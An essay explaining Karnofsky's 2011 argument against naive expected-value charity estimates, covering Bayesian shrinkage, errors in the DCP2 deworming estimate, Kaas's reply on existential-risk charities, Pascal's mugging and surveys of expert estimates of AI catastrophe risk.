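Karnofsky also criticized a website, the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy. Its figures implied that lobbying for more foreign aid was 8 to 22 times as good as giving to VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell recommended.

Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support. They argued that humanity's survival is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would give these charities the highest expected value. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) later denied that he had meant to rule out such charities, and wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause.

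### Informal objections

Karnofsky began with cases in which EEV conflicts with common sense. He trusted these intuitions more than the mathematics that followed them.

- Someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Under EEV, they should fund the research.
- Estimates of how much good people can do for strangers vary more than estimates for family and neighbours, and there are far more strangers. The highest estimate will therefore nearly always be for helping strangers, and altruists would put nearly all their resources into helping people they know little about.
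- Charities would have no reason to be open about their work. A charity could attract donors by announcing a programme with a high estimated value and hiding any sign that it was achieving less.
- If people believed that controlling the weather had by far the highest expected value, they would struggle to justify a costly investigation of whether they could control it at all.

The weather example needs a qualification, because an expected-value calculation can include the value of gathering information. Suppose a weather project has a 10% chance of achieving 1,000 units of good and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 100. The next best use of the money achieves 10. A perfect test would let the donor switch to the alternative in the 90% of cases where the project is useless. This adds nine units of expected value, so the donor could justify spending up to about 8% of the budget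 on the test. If the alternative achieved only one unit, the limit would be less than 1%. EEV therefore justifies less checking as the top option's apparent lead grows, whereas Karnofsky thought checking mattered most when a large lead was based on little information.

### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky thought a choice between two restaurants showed the problem most clearly. A new restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking by the average favours the new restaurant, but most people would trust the older one more.

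The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by using the formula

score = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

where v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average across all beers (3.66 at the time), and m was set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten average reviews. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, and one with 100 of them scores 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

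This is the shrinkage formula with a weight of v/(v + m). Karnofsky pointed out that BeerAdvocate gave no reason for setting m at 10 instead of 1 or 100, and he found it unclear what a good reason would look like. Under the normal model, the right m is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality among beers. If the corresponding standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.3 stars, m should be 4. A site with millions of reviews can estimate both variances.

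Some choices don't require much precision about m. For example, the older restaurant ranks first unless m is below about 0.7. But Karnofsky recalled that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it lowered m, and lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top.

A charity evaluator has much less information for setting a prior. The prior mean for a deworming charity could be the average value of deworming charities, of health charities, of all charities or of all altruistic spending, and Karnofsky had none of these figures.

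### Why wilder claims count for less

GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for charities. His model combined a normal prior with normal errors, which gives the shrinkage formula.

Karnofsky applied it to extravagant claims. Suppose that the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates the value at X, but the estimate is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. The estimate's weight is 1/(1 + X²), and the posterior mean is

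X / (X² + 1)

When X is large, this is just under 1/X. The bigger the claim, the less it is worth.

Defenders of extravagant claims often argue that even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% chance still gives the action a high expected value. The table compares this seemingly generous discount with the model's result.

| Estimate (X) | Posterior mean | Estimate after a 99.99% discount |
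|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The discount divides every estimate by 10,000, which is too much for estimates below about 100 and too little for those above. The model divides an estimate of one million by about a trillion. Karnofsky had the same complaint about analysts who multiply an optimistic estimate by 1%, 10% or 20%. The right adjustment depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, and analysts who choose a round number because it seems modest ignore these factors.

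Karnofsky used this result to answer Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and backs the demand with an incredible threat. In 2014 Karnofsky described a similar pattern in arguments about charity. Someone is unsure how likely a proposal is to save 10⁵⁰ lives and, afraid of seeming overconfident, gives it at least a one in a million chance. They conclude that the proposal is worth 10⁴⁴ lives, and so become certain that it is overwhelmingly valuable.

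The posterior mean falls only because the error grows with the estimate. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 in every case, the posterior mean would be 0.099 for an estimate of 10 and 9.9 for an estimate of 1,000.

### The curve and its assumptions

Karnofsky defended the assumption that an estimate's error grows with the estimate later in 2011, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. On the scale used there, 0 is the good done by giving $1,000 to an average charity, and 1 is the good done by giving it to a charity one standard deviation better, which puts it in the top 16%. As the estimate rises from 0, the posterior mean rises to a maximum of 0.5 when the estimate is 1, and then falls.

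In this model, the right figure has a 16% chance of being zero or less, whatever the estimate. The likely range is 0 to 2 for an estimate of 1, and 0 to 2,000 for an estimate of 1,000. Nearly all charities lie between −3 and 3 on this scale, so an estimate with a range of 2,000 can't help tell them apart.

A commenter, Ron Noble, found it very counterintuitive that a higher estimate could be worse news. He added that, under these assumptions, the more likely a charity seems to be the best ever, the more likely it must also be the worst. Karnofsky replied that the second problem doesn't arise with log-normal distributions, and that the falling curve matched his own reactions. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have immediately suspected a mistake.

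Toby Ord, a philosopher and the other co-founder of Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. For an estimate of X, he suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the posterior mean still falls eventually, but only after reaching a maximum of 1 at an estimate of 2. With the square root, the posterior mean is X/(X + 1), which rises toward 1 and never falls. If the error grows more slowly than the square root, the posterior mean has no upper limit. Karnofsky answered that the error has to be proportional to the estimate to keep the chance of a worthless result constant, which he thought was reasonable for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

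Errors proportional to the estimate don't guarantee that the curve falls. In the earlier log-normal example, the analyst's guesses were typically off by a factor of 13, however high the estimate was. Making that estimate 100 times higher would roughly double the posterior median. If value is measured on a logarithmic scale, as Karnofsky thought his analysis could easily be adapted to do, the curve falls only if the error factor grows with the estimate.

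The disagreement is therefore about whether an enormous estimate is as likely to be completely wrong as a modest one. That is plausible when the estimate is enormous because of a guess, such as the chance that a small group will change the course of history, but less so when it is large because of something well measured, such as how many people catch a common disease.

### The value of independent evidence

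Karnofsky then asked what happens if an evaluator makes several equally rough estimates of the same charity, and all of them come out at X. If the errors are independent, K estimates together have an error variance of X²/K, and the posterior mean is

KX / (K + X²)

| Number of estimates (K) | Each estimate is 1 | Each estimate is 5 | Each estimate is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
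| 4 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 2.50 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With K estimates, the posterior mean can be at most half the square root of K, so doubling that maximum takes four times as many estimates. When there are few estimates and the estimated value, X, is high, the posterior mean is roughly K/X, and a second estimate almost doubles it. When there are many estimates, the posterior mean is close to X. Karnofsky concluded that evaluators should concentrate on comparing the numbers if their information is good and on getting better information if it is poor.

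The table shows the result if all the estimates agree. Under a skeptical prior, a charity that first scored 20 will probably score much lower on the second estimate.

The estimates also have to be independent, and formal estimates of the same charity tend to rely on the same data and simplifications. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates are only as informative as two independent ones. GiveWell therefore preferred to examine a charity from different angles, looking for places where its story might not match reality. It used cost-effectiveness as a threshold that a charity had to meet, and gave little extra credit for a higher estimate.

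### Errors in a widely cited estimate

A month after the August post, GiveWell published an example of how wrong a respected estimate can be. Crouch's figure came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a major report funded by the Gates Foundation. It estimated that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY, which made the treatment the second most cost-effective health intervention in the report. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how GiveWell corresponded with six scholars over several months, obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43 per DALY. The people who produced the original estimate confirmed the major errors.

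Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from curing one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet implied that about 22% of children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America had it, but the correct figure was about 0.23%. Its creator had counted everyone at risk as a sufferer, which inflated the number by a factor of 20, and had treated a figure for a million children as a figure for about 209,000, which inflated it by another factor of five. The spreadsheet's severity score for the impairment was also almost as high as for blindness, because a standard reference work had swapped the impairment's score with that of another symptom.

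GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* lists the results its staff got as they corrected the spreadsheet.

| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| With the roundworm severity score corrected | $24 |
| With the number of sufferers and a whipworm severity score corrected instead | $256 |
| With all of these corrected | $529 |
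| With the duration of a whipworm symptom also corrected | $326 |
| With long-term effects added | $138 |

One of the errors had overstated the cost of deworming. DCP2 also misprinted the cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, on one page as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, when it should have been $336 to $692. GiveWell considered the corrected figures too pessimistic, and its own best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, roughly 9 to 23 times the published $3.41.

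GiveWell had picked the deworming estimate partly because it looked suspicious. Another study had put the cost at $280 per DALY. A suspicious figure near the top of a ranking is likely to contain more errors than a typical one, so this case doesn't show how reliable the rest of DCP2 was. A GiveWell analyst agreed that the estimate was unusually likely to be wrong, because more extreme estimates tend to contain more extreme errors, which is close to the reasoning behind the optimizer's curse. The philosopher Nick Beckstead was still 90% confident that simple mistakes had not thrown off another highly rated estimate by a factor of 100, and 70% confident that they had not thrown it off by a factor of ten.

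People drew opposite lessons from the case. Crouch was impressed and admitted that he would have thought such errors very unlikely. But he argued that they showed the need for more research on cost-effectiveness, since simple checks could improve the estimates so much. He also warned that an evaluator who looks only for reasons to doubt a charity will find some, even if the charity is as good as it seemed.

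GiveWell leaned toward investing less in such estimates. It argued that they were too simple and too sensitive to small changes, and that nobody had noticed the mistakes in the five years since publication. It added that making the calculations more realistic would make them harder for disease experts to check. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the $3.5 million spent on the project was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid, and that paying independent teams to challenge the top-rated estimates would probably improve them greatly.

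In *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), Giving What We Can replaced its original estimate of about $5 per DALY with one of about $170, based on newer work by GiveWell. It still thought deworming might be as good as mosquito nets, because deworming charities hand their programmes over to governments. It reasoned that this could plausibly multiply the benefit by five, although it had no reliable figure.

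### Bad calculation or too much calculation?

Ord agreed with much of the August post, and said that Giving What We Can already informally adjusted estimates toward the average, and adjusted them more when the evidence was weak. But he thought Karnofsky might have confused the goal of maximising expected value with the way people calculate it. In Ord's view, donors who calculate expected values correctly should choose the option with the highest one, and Karnofsky should have criticised the use of unadjusted figures instead.

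Karnofsky accepted this reading of the post, but doubted that Ord agreed with its substance. Giving What We Can's recommendations closely followed the DCP2 ranking, and the organization had published no analysis of how large the errors might be. Crouch had also written that symmetrical uncertainty counts against an intervention only if the donor is averse to risk. That is false in the normal model, where shrinkage lowers any estimate above the prior mean, even for a donor who cares only about expected value. Ord replied that Giving What We Can quoted raw figures because it had no others, and that people tend to dislike adjusted figures because they depend on someone's subjective prior.

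Ord also disputed the shape of the prior. A normal distribution gives successes like smallpox eradication almost no probability. A log-normal distribution gives them more, but Ord thought it was still too little, and it gives no probability to interventions that do harm. Karnofsky believed that most other plausible distributions would lead to the same broad conclusions, though he had not proved it.

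Amodei thought the problem was not limited to bad arithmetic. Maximising expected value might be the right goal in theory, but writing down probabilities and payoffs is often the wrong level of abstraction, like explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. Nobody can calculate the value of promoting the rule of law, because it works through small changes in the behaviour of millions of people. It may be more accurate to reason that stability and good incentives are very valuable. Amodei also worried that people forget how uncertain numbers are once they write them down.

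Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, replied that charitable projects can differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. Sinick wanted to combine calculation with expert opinion and common sense, especially when comparing ways to reduce catastrophic risks. Amodei disagreed about those risks, arguing that if people understand a threat well enough to counter it, they should obviously act, and if they don't, a detailed model won't help. That argument may settle whether to work on a threat, but a funder with several feasible interventions and a limited budget still has to decide which is best, and by how much.

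Karnofsky was open to formal adjustments in principle but thought they were rarely feasible. He believed his brain drew on far more cases than he could name, and that a formal prior based only on what he could justify might be much less accurate than his gut feeling. For example, he preferred mosquito nets to deworming partly because deaths are easier to count than disabilities, and because several trials and national campaigns had found similar benefits from nets. Both facts affect how much to trust the estimates, but he couldn't see how to put a number on either. He conceded that people can use gut feelings as an excuse to believe what they want, and hoped stating his intuitions openly would let others challenge them.

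The former GiveWell analyst at Coverage Critic doubted that Karnofsky's approach was Bayesian. Anyone who can describe their prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify that prior well, so Karnofsky's reluctance to do so suggested to the analyst that his intuitions were not really priors. The analyst considered the approach sensible, but thought that calling it Bayesian made ordinary critical thinking sound like a mathematical procedure.

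There is also evidence against relying on judgement. A commenter, Tobi Fankhänel, cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple formulas with crude weights often predict better than experts do, because people apply their own criteria inconsistently. Karnofsky agreed that this can happen, but replied that an EEV calculation is usually more complicated than such formulas and relies on guesses for many of its inputs. Beckstead also defended calculation, arguing that a gut feeling is even less transparent. The deworming case supports him, because GiveWell found the errors by checking a calculation that someone had recorded in a spreadsheet, and it could not have checked an intuition that way.

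### How the argument differs from the optimizer's curse

Karnofsky doesn't mention the optimizer's curse in the August post, although Coverage Critic noted that the post covers closely related ideas. His objection about strangers describes a case of the curse, in which the highest of many rough estimates tends to exceed the highest of a few reliable ones. Muehlhauser connected Karnofsky's argument to the curse the following month in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

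Karnofsky's main argument applies even to a single option, whereas the optimizer's curse comes from choosing among several. In his model, a charity with an estimate of 5 and an error standard deviation of 5 has a posterior mean of 0.19, whether the evaluator looked at one charity or 1,000.

The two arguments also rest on different assumptions. Smith and Winkler's proof that the highest estimate tends to be too high holds for any set of true values, so it doesn't require a prior. Karnofsky's argument does require one, because without some belief about how good charities usually are, we have no reason to think that a single estimate of 5 is too high. A critic who rejects Karnofsky's prior can therefore reject his conclusion about a particular charity, but will still face the optimizer's curse when choosing among many.

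When all the estimates are equally reliable, the optimizer's curse usually leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes the top-ranked option likely to do worse than estimated. Karnofsky was mainly concerned with estimates that differ in reliability, and he advised preferring a well-supported charity with a reasonably high estimate to a poorly supported one with a very high estimate.

GiveWell later addressed the optimizer's curse by name in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It said that it mostly guards against the curse by skeptically adjusting the key inputs to its models, though it saw some room for improvement.

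## Does a skeptical prior defeat the case for reducing AI risk?

In Karnofsky's 2011 model, a rough estimate counts for less the more extravagant it is. Estimates of the value of preventing human extinction are both extravagant and rough, so it was natural to read the model as an argument against charities that work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) is a detailed reply. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, funded the essay and stood to gain from its conclusion.

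In "Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity," Steven Kaas argued that adjusting an estimate can count the same prior twice, that only an extreme prior would make work on existential risk a bad use of money, and that nobody has good grounds for a prior that extreme. Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had always agreed with the title. He was criticizing charities that give no strong argument for their own impact and rely on the size of the stakes. He and Kaas still disagreed about how much evidence such a charity needs.

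### Counting a prior twice

Shrinking an estimate toward a prior is appropriate only if nobody has already adjusted it, but analysts often tone down results that look too good. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the evidence alone points to a value of 4, and the prior and the evidence deserve equal weight. An analyst who takes the prior into account will report 2. If a funder with the same prior mistakes this for a raw estimate and halves it again, they will get 1 instead of the correct 2. The funder should adjust the analyst's figure only to the extent that their priors differ.

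Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended adjusting twice for the same reason. He thought some reasons for doubt belong in the calculation, such as a replication rate of only 10% for studies of a certain kind, and others belong in the prior, such as the generally low chance that any given action is the best one available. Kaas considered double counting a secondary issue and conceded that an intuitive adjustment might still be better than none.

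### How low the probability has to be

Kaas used an imaginary charity to show how a prior can overwhelm an estimate. The charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worthless, a 50% chance of doing one unit of good and a 0.01% chance of doing 100 units. Their expected value is 0.51, nearly all of it from the one-unit outcome. An analyst then reports that the value is 100. The analyst is right half of the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the value is 100 than if it is not. The report raises the chance of 100 units to 0.04%, but the expected value only to 0.54.

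Karnofsky's model has the same structure, but its prior is far more extreme. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than a value at the mean. The evidence is also very weak. Because the error grows with the estimate, an estimate of X is only 1.65 times as likely when the true value is X as when it is zero, whether X is five or five million.

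Kaas then asked how low the probability would have to be for a real charity. He treated each estimate as an all-or-nothing bet, in which the intervention either achieves everything claimed for it or does nothing. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk at the Singularity Summit that research on AI risk saves eight present lives per dollar in expectation. Kaas took good international aid to save one life per $1,000. The claimed benefit of the research is therefore 8,000 times as large, so it does less good per dollar than aid only if the estimate's chance of being right is below about 1 in 10,000. Counting future generations, as well as people already alive, would lower this threshold much further.

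The case for reducing a better-understood risk can be weaker when only present lives count. Asteroids large enough to cause human extinction hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, a probability of one in a million per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent impact. By Kaas's rough figures, that is about $10,000 per present life saved in expectation, ten times the cost of saving a life through aid. The programme does more good per dollar than aid only if humanity's whole future is worth at least ten times as much as everyone alive today.

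The all-or-nothing assumption leaves out partial success, which would only add to the research's expected value. It also leaves out possible harm, which is a bigger problem. If Salamon's estimate has a 1% chance of being right, harm averaging about 1% of the claimed benefit in the other cases would cancel the expected benefit. Kaas acknowledged that a donor would have to check for harm, and that organisations tend to overestimate their own effectiveness.

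Kaas did not work out whether a log-normal prior would have to be extreme too, but the shrinkage formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the average charity saves one life per million dollars, and Salamon's estimate has a typical error of a factor of 13, as in the earlier example with five guesses. If one standard deviation of the prior is a factor of ten, the posterior mean is one life per $860, slightly better than aid. If it is a factor of about three, the posterior mean is one life per $71,000, far worse than aid. But under that narrower prior, the chance that any given charity saves a life for $1,000 or less is about 1 in 40 billion, so a funder who held it would have to doubt the aid charities as well.

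### Successes that a normal prior rules out

Carl Shulman had made a similar objection in the comments on GiveWell's second 2011 post. Under a normal prior, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. If the average charity has zero value, one that is 100 times as good as a charity at the 90th percentile is 128 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of that is below 1 in 10³⁵⁰⁰, so no evidence could make it believable, because a hoax or a mistake would always be a more likely explanation.

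Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Shulman also mentioned smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties greatly increased harvests. Someone with a normal prior couldn't believe in these successes even in hindsight. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable if taken literally, but thought a log-normal one was quite defensible.

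Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had defended explicit calculation against Karnofsky, offered a better defence of a narrow prior. He argued that the prior should describe how much good people could reasonably have expected an action to do, not how much it did. A few stocks rise a hundredfold, but that doesn't show that investors could have identified them in advance. This argument weakens the historical examples, since few people could have foreseen how much the Green Revolution would achieve. It weakens the example of vaccination less, because donors today can learn from experiments and government statistics how cheap vaccination is.

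Shulman also argued that the normal prior leads to an absurd conclusion, and he called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, tracking asteroids is immensely valuable, because it protects all the people who might live later. But under the prior, charities that valuable are practically impossible. Someone who accepts the prior would therefore have to conclude that humanity is almost certainly doomed, which nobody should be able to learn by thinking about charities. Karnofsky replied that the risk of extinction might be low, or that many scattered efforts might reduce it without any one charity making much difference.

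Beckstead and Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary charity may affect the distant future too. Saving lives might speed up economic growth or make society more stable, so existential risk charities might not be astronomically better than aid. Kaas tried to estimate the effect of faster growth. He supposed that a country of 100 million people brings forward humanity's expansion into space by one month, and used an estimate that each year of delay loses about one in several billion of the galaxies within reach. On these assumptions, a $1 billion project would do more for the long-term future than aid if it had even a one in several trillion chance of preventing extinction. Karnofsky thought the comparison was invalid, because faster development might also reduce the risk of extinction.

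### The tail condition

Karnofsky accepted that the right prior might be neither normal nor log-normal. He wrote that the important question is whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, a promised impact ten times larger is more than ten times less likely, so larger promises have lower expected value before anyone has seen evidence. If it doesn't, the largest possible impacts can dominate the calculation, however unlikely they are.

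A power law shows the difference. With a minimum impact of 10, the probability of an impact of at least X is (10/X)ᵃ, where a is the exponent. The table measures impact in lives saved per million dollars.

| Impact (X) | Probability of at least X, exponent 1.5 | X times probability | Probability of at least X, exponent 0.5 | X times probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
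| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The average impact is 30 lives with an exponent of 1.5 but infinite with an exponent of 0.5, so under the second prior a funder would expect infinite value from a charity they knew nothing about. Karnofsky believed his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior that meets the condition, and that any other prior would have strange implications.

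Kaas used the first of these power laws to argue that meeting the condition isn't enough to defeat the case for existential risk charities. Suppose that an aid charity claims an impact of at least 1,000, which has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and an existential risk charity claims at least 100,000, which has a prior probability of 1 in a million. Even if the funder is certain of the aid charity's claim, the existential risk charity is the better choice if its own claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. To raise that probability from 1 in a million to 1%, the evidence must be about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising the aid charity's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 99% takes evidence about ten times as strong.

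People often overcome prior odds longer than 10,000 to one. If someone runs into a friend in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but a good look is enough to recognize them. Kaas also noted that most of the million charities on which the prior is based aren't trying to have an enormous impact, and that a funder can exclude them at a glance. Karnofsky agreed that strong evidence can quickly overturn a tiny prior.

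But a friend's face is good evidence because hardly any strangers share it. An impressive calculation is good evidence only if few ineffective charities could produce one, and Karnofsky thought that many could. In his experience, rough calculations could have shown enormous value for a great many actions, few of which had worked out.

Kaas asked exactly how many such claims had failed. If each really had a 10% chance of enormous success, 20 in a row would still fail 12% of the time. Someone who started with no view about the success rate, and saw n claims fail and none succeed, would give the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Nearly 100 failures would be needed to bring this down to 1%, and about 8,000 to bring it below the threshold for Salamon's estimate. A record of failed grand claims is therefore a good reason to expect much less than a charity promises, but it can't easily justify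 treating the promise as impossible.

### Pascal's mugging

Priors that fail the tail condition leave a funder open to Pascal's mugging, a term Eliezer Yudkowsky invented for reasoning he considered a fallacy. A stranger demands money and threatens to harm people if refused. However unlikely it is that the stranger can carry out the threat, an expected-value calculation will favour paying if the threat is to harm enough people.

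This is hard to avoid because a number can become much larger without taking much longer to describe. Solomonoff induction formalizes the idea that simpler explanations are more likely by basing a hypothesis's probability on the length of the computer program needed to express it. A program that refers to 10 to the power of ten billion is barely longer than one that refers to ten billion. Under this rule, the larger threat is only somewhat less likely, even though its stakes are vastly higher.

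Karnofsky regarded this as a reason to reject any prior that fails the tail condition. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a view of how the world works, so people can't choose one on the grounds that it leads to reasonable-sounding decisions. He imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people today could save, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, so their prior can't be as low as they might think.

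The economist Robin Hanson suggested a justification for a prior that falls quickly. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others. The chance of being someone who controls the fate of N people should then fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, which cancels out the size of the threat. Yudkowsky calculated that a scenario with 10⁵⁰ future lives would need 166 bits of evidence to overcome this penalty, as much as 166 heads in a row from Kaas's coin would provide. He thought that much evidence could conceivably be obtained. Another commenter thought it was a lot to expect from a novel argument.

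Another solution is to cap how much any outcome can matter, so that no threat can be large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Karnofsky rejected this too. He thought a donor should be willing to pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, as long as the calculation is well supported.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) is a dialogue about whether people can protect themselves from this kind of mugging by allowing for errors in their own probabilities. Pascal has just given his wallet, worth one unit of value, to a mugger who promised him 10¹⁸ days of happy life, each also worth one unit. He put the chance that the mugger was honest at 10⁻¹⁶, so the offer seemed to be worth 100 units. His friend Arnauld suggests making a plan for the next mugger, since nobody can judge such tiny probabilities reliably.

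In the first example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess at a mugger's chance is right only half the time. The mugger hears the guess and promises just enough days to make the offer seem worth 1.5 units. Whatever Pascal guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Real expected value |
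|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest, because a very low guess of a mugger's honesty is probably too low. Even with the higher guess, allowing for mistakes only halves the value of the original offer, from 100 units to about 50.

Russell's second example uses normal distributions on a logarithmic scale. Pascal's prior for the chance of honesty is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the error in his estimate has a standard deviation of three. Arnauld says Pascal should discount an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, but these parameters give no discount. The estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 9), or 31%, so the posterior median is about 590 times lower than the estimate. However, the expected value depends on the posterior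 mean, which is 2.6 × 10⁻¹². This is higher than the estimate because the prior's long upper tail raises the prior mean to 4 × 10⁻¹².

The published discount fits a prior centred on 10⁻²⁰ instead, as do the other figures Russell gives for this example. With that prior, the discount is a factor of about 224, so Pascal should refuse an offer that seems worth 100 times its price and accept one that seems worth 1,000 times its price.

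The mistake doesn't affect Russell's main conclusion. For any given estimate, the discount is finite and doesn't depend on how many days the mugger promises, so a large enough promise always overcomes it. But in Karnofsky's model, the discount grows with the promise. Allowing for errors in a probability is therefore not enough to justify refusing the mugger. The promise must also become less believable as it grows, as it does when the tail condition holds.

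### When catastrophe is not a remote possibility

The case for reducing AI risk resembles Pascal's mugging only if it depends on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that people who work on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities, and that he would not take on a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Kaas wrote that MIRI did not think its work was almost certainly irrelevant, and would have chosen another strategy if it had.

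Many experts now consider an AI catastrophe quite likely. In the largest survey to ask for a probability, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). More recent figures appear in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

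| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | AI catastrophe |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (March 2026) | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction from AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
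| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | AI catastrophe |

These estimates are very rough. They cover different outcomes and periods, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". People who study AI risk may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who haven't thought much about the problem.

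Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than researchers' estimates do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% across 241 models, with 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

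Shrinking expert estimates of AI risk toward a skeptical prior doesn't make them tiny. Suppose a funder's prior mean for the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and that an expert estimate of 10% is typically wrong by a factor of three. The posterior mean is then about 6%. To reach a posterior mean of one in a million, the funder would have to be almost certain from the start that the experts were wrong.

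Karnofsky and Amodei, who developed the 2011 model, have both come to take AI risk very seriously. In a comment on GiveWell's August 2011 post, Amodei wrote that the existential risks he then took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity remains reckless, and thought humanity was taking far more risk than it should. Both have a stake in an AI company. They can hold these views without abandoning the 2011 argument, because its prior was about how much good an action does, not how likely a catastrophe is.

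### The difference one intervention makes

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that any particular intervention reduces it. Yudkowsky's breakdown of Salamon's estimate keeps the two questions apart:

- an 80% chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards
- a 40% chance that people manage to develop safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed

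The product is about 8%. The first two figures imply a 64% risk without safeguards, and replacing that with 10% would lower the product by a factor of about six. The last figure could be wrong by a much larger factor. One commenter objected that a donor would need to be 30% confident of having picked the one organisation without which everyone dies. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, because hardly anyone else had been working on the problem and any later success would probably owe something to MIRI.

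A donation can have a tiny effect per dollar without being a Pascal's mugging. Kaas pointed out that one donation to a political campaign or to medical research also hardly changes the chance of success, and few people consider such donations irrational. The case for donating depends on whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success and how much an additional donation adds to that chance.

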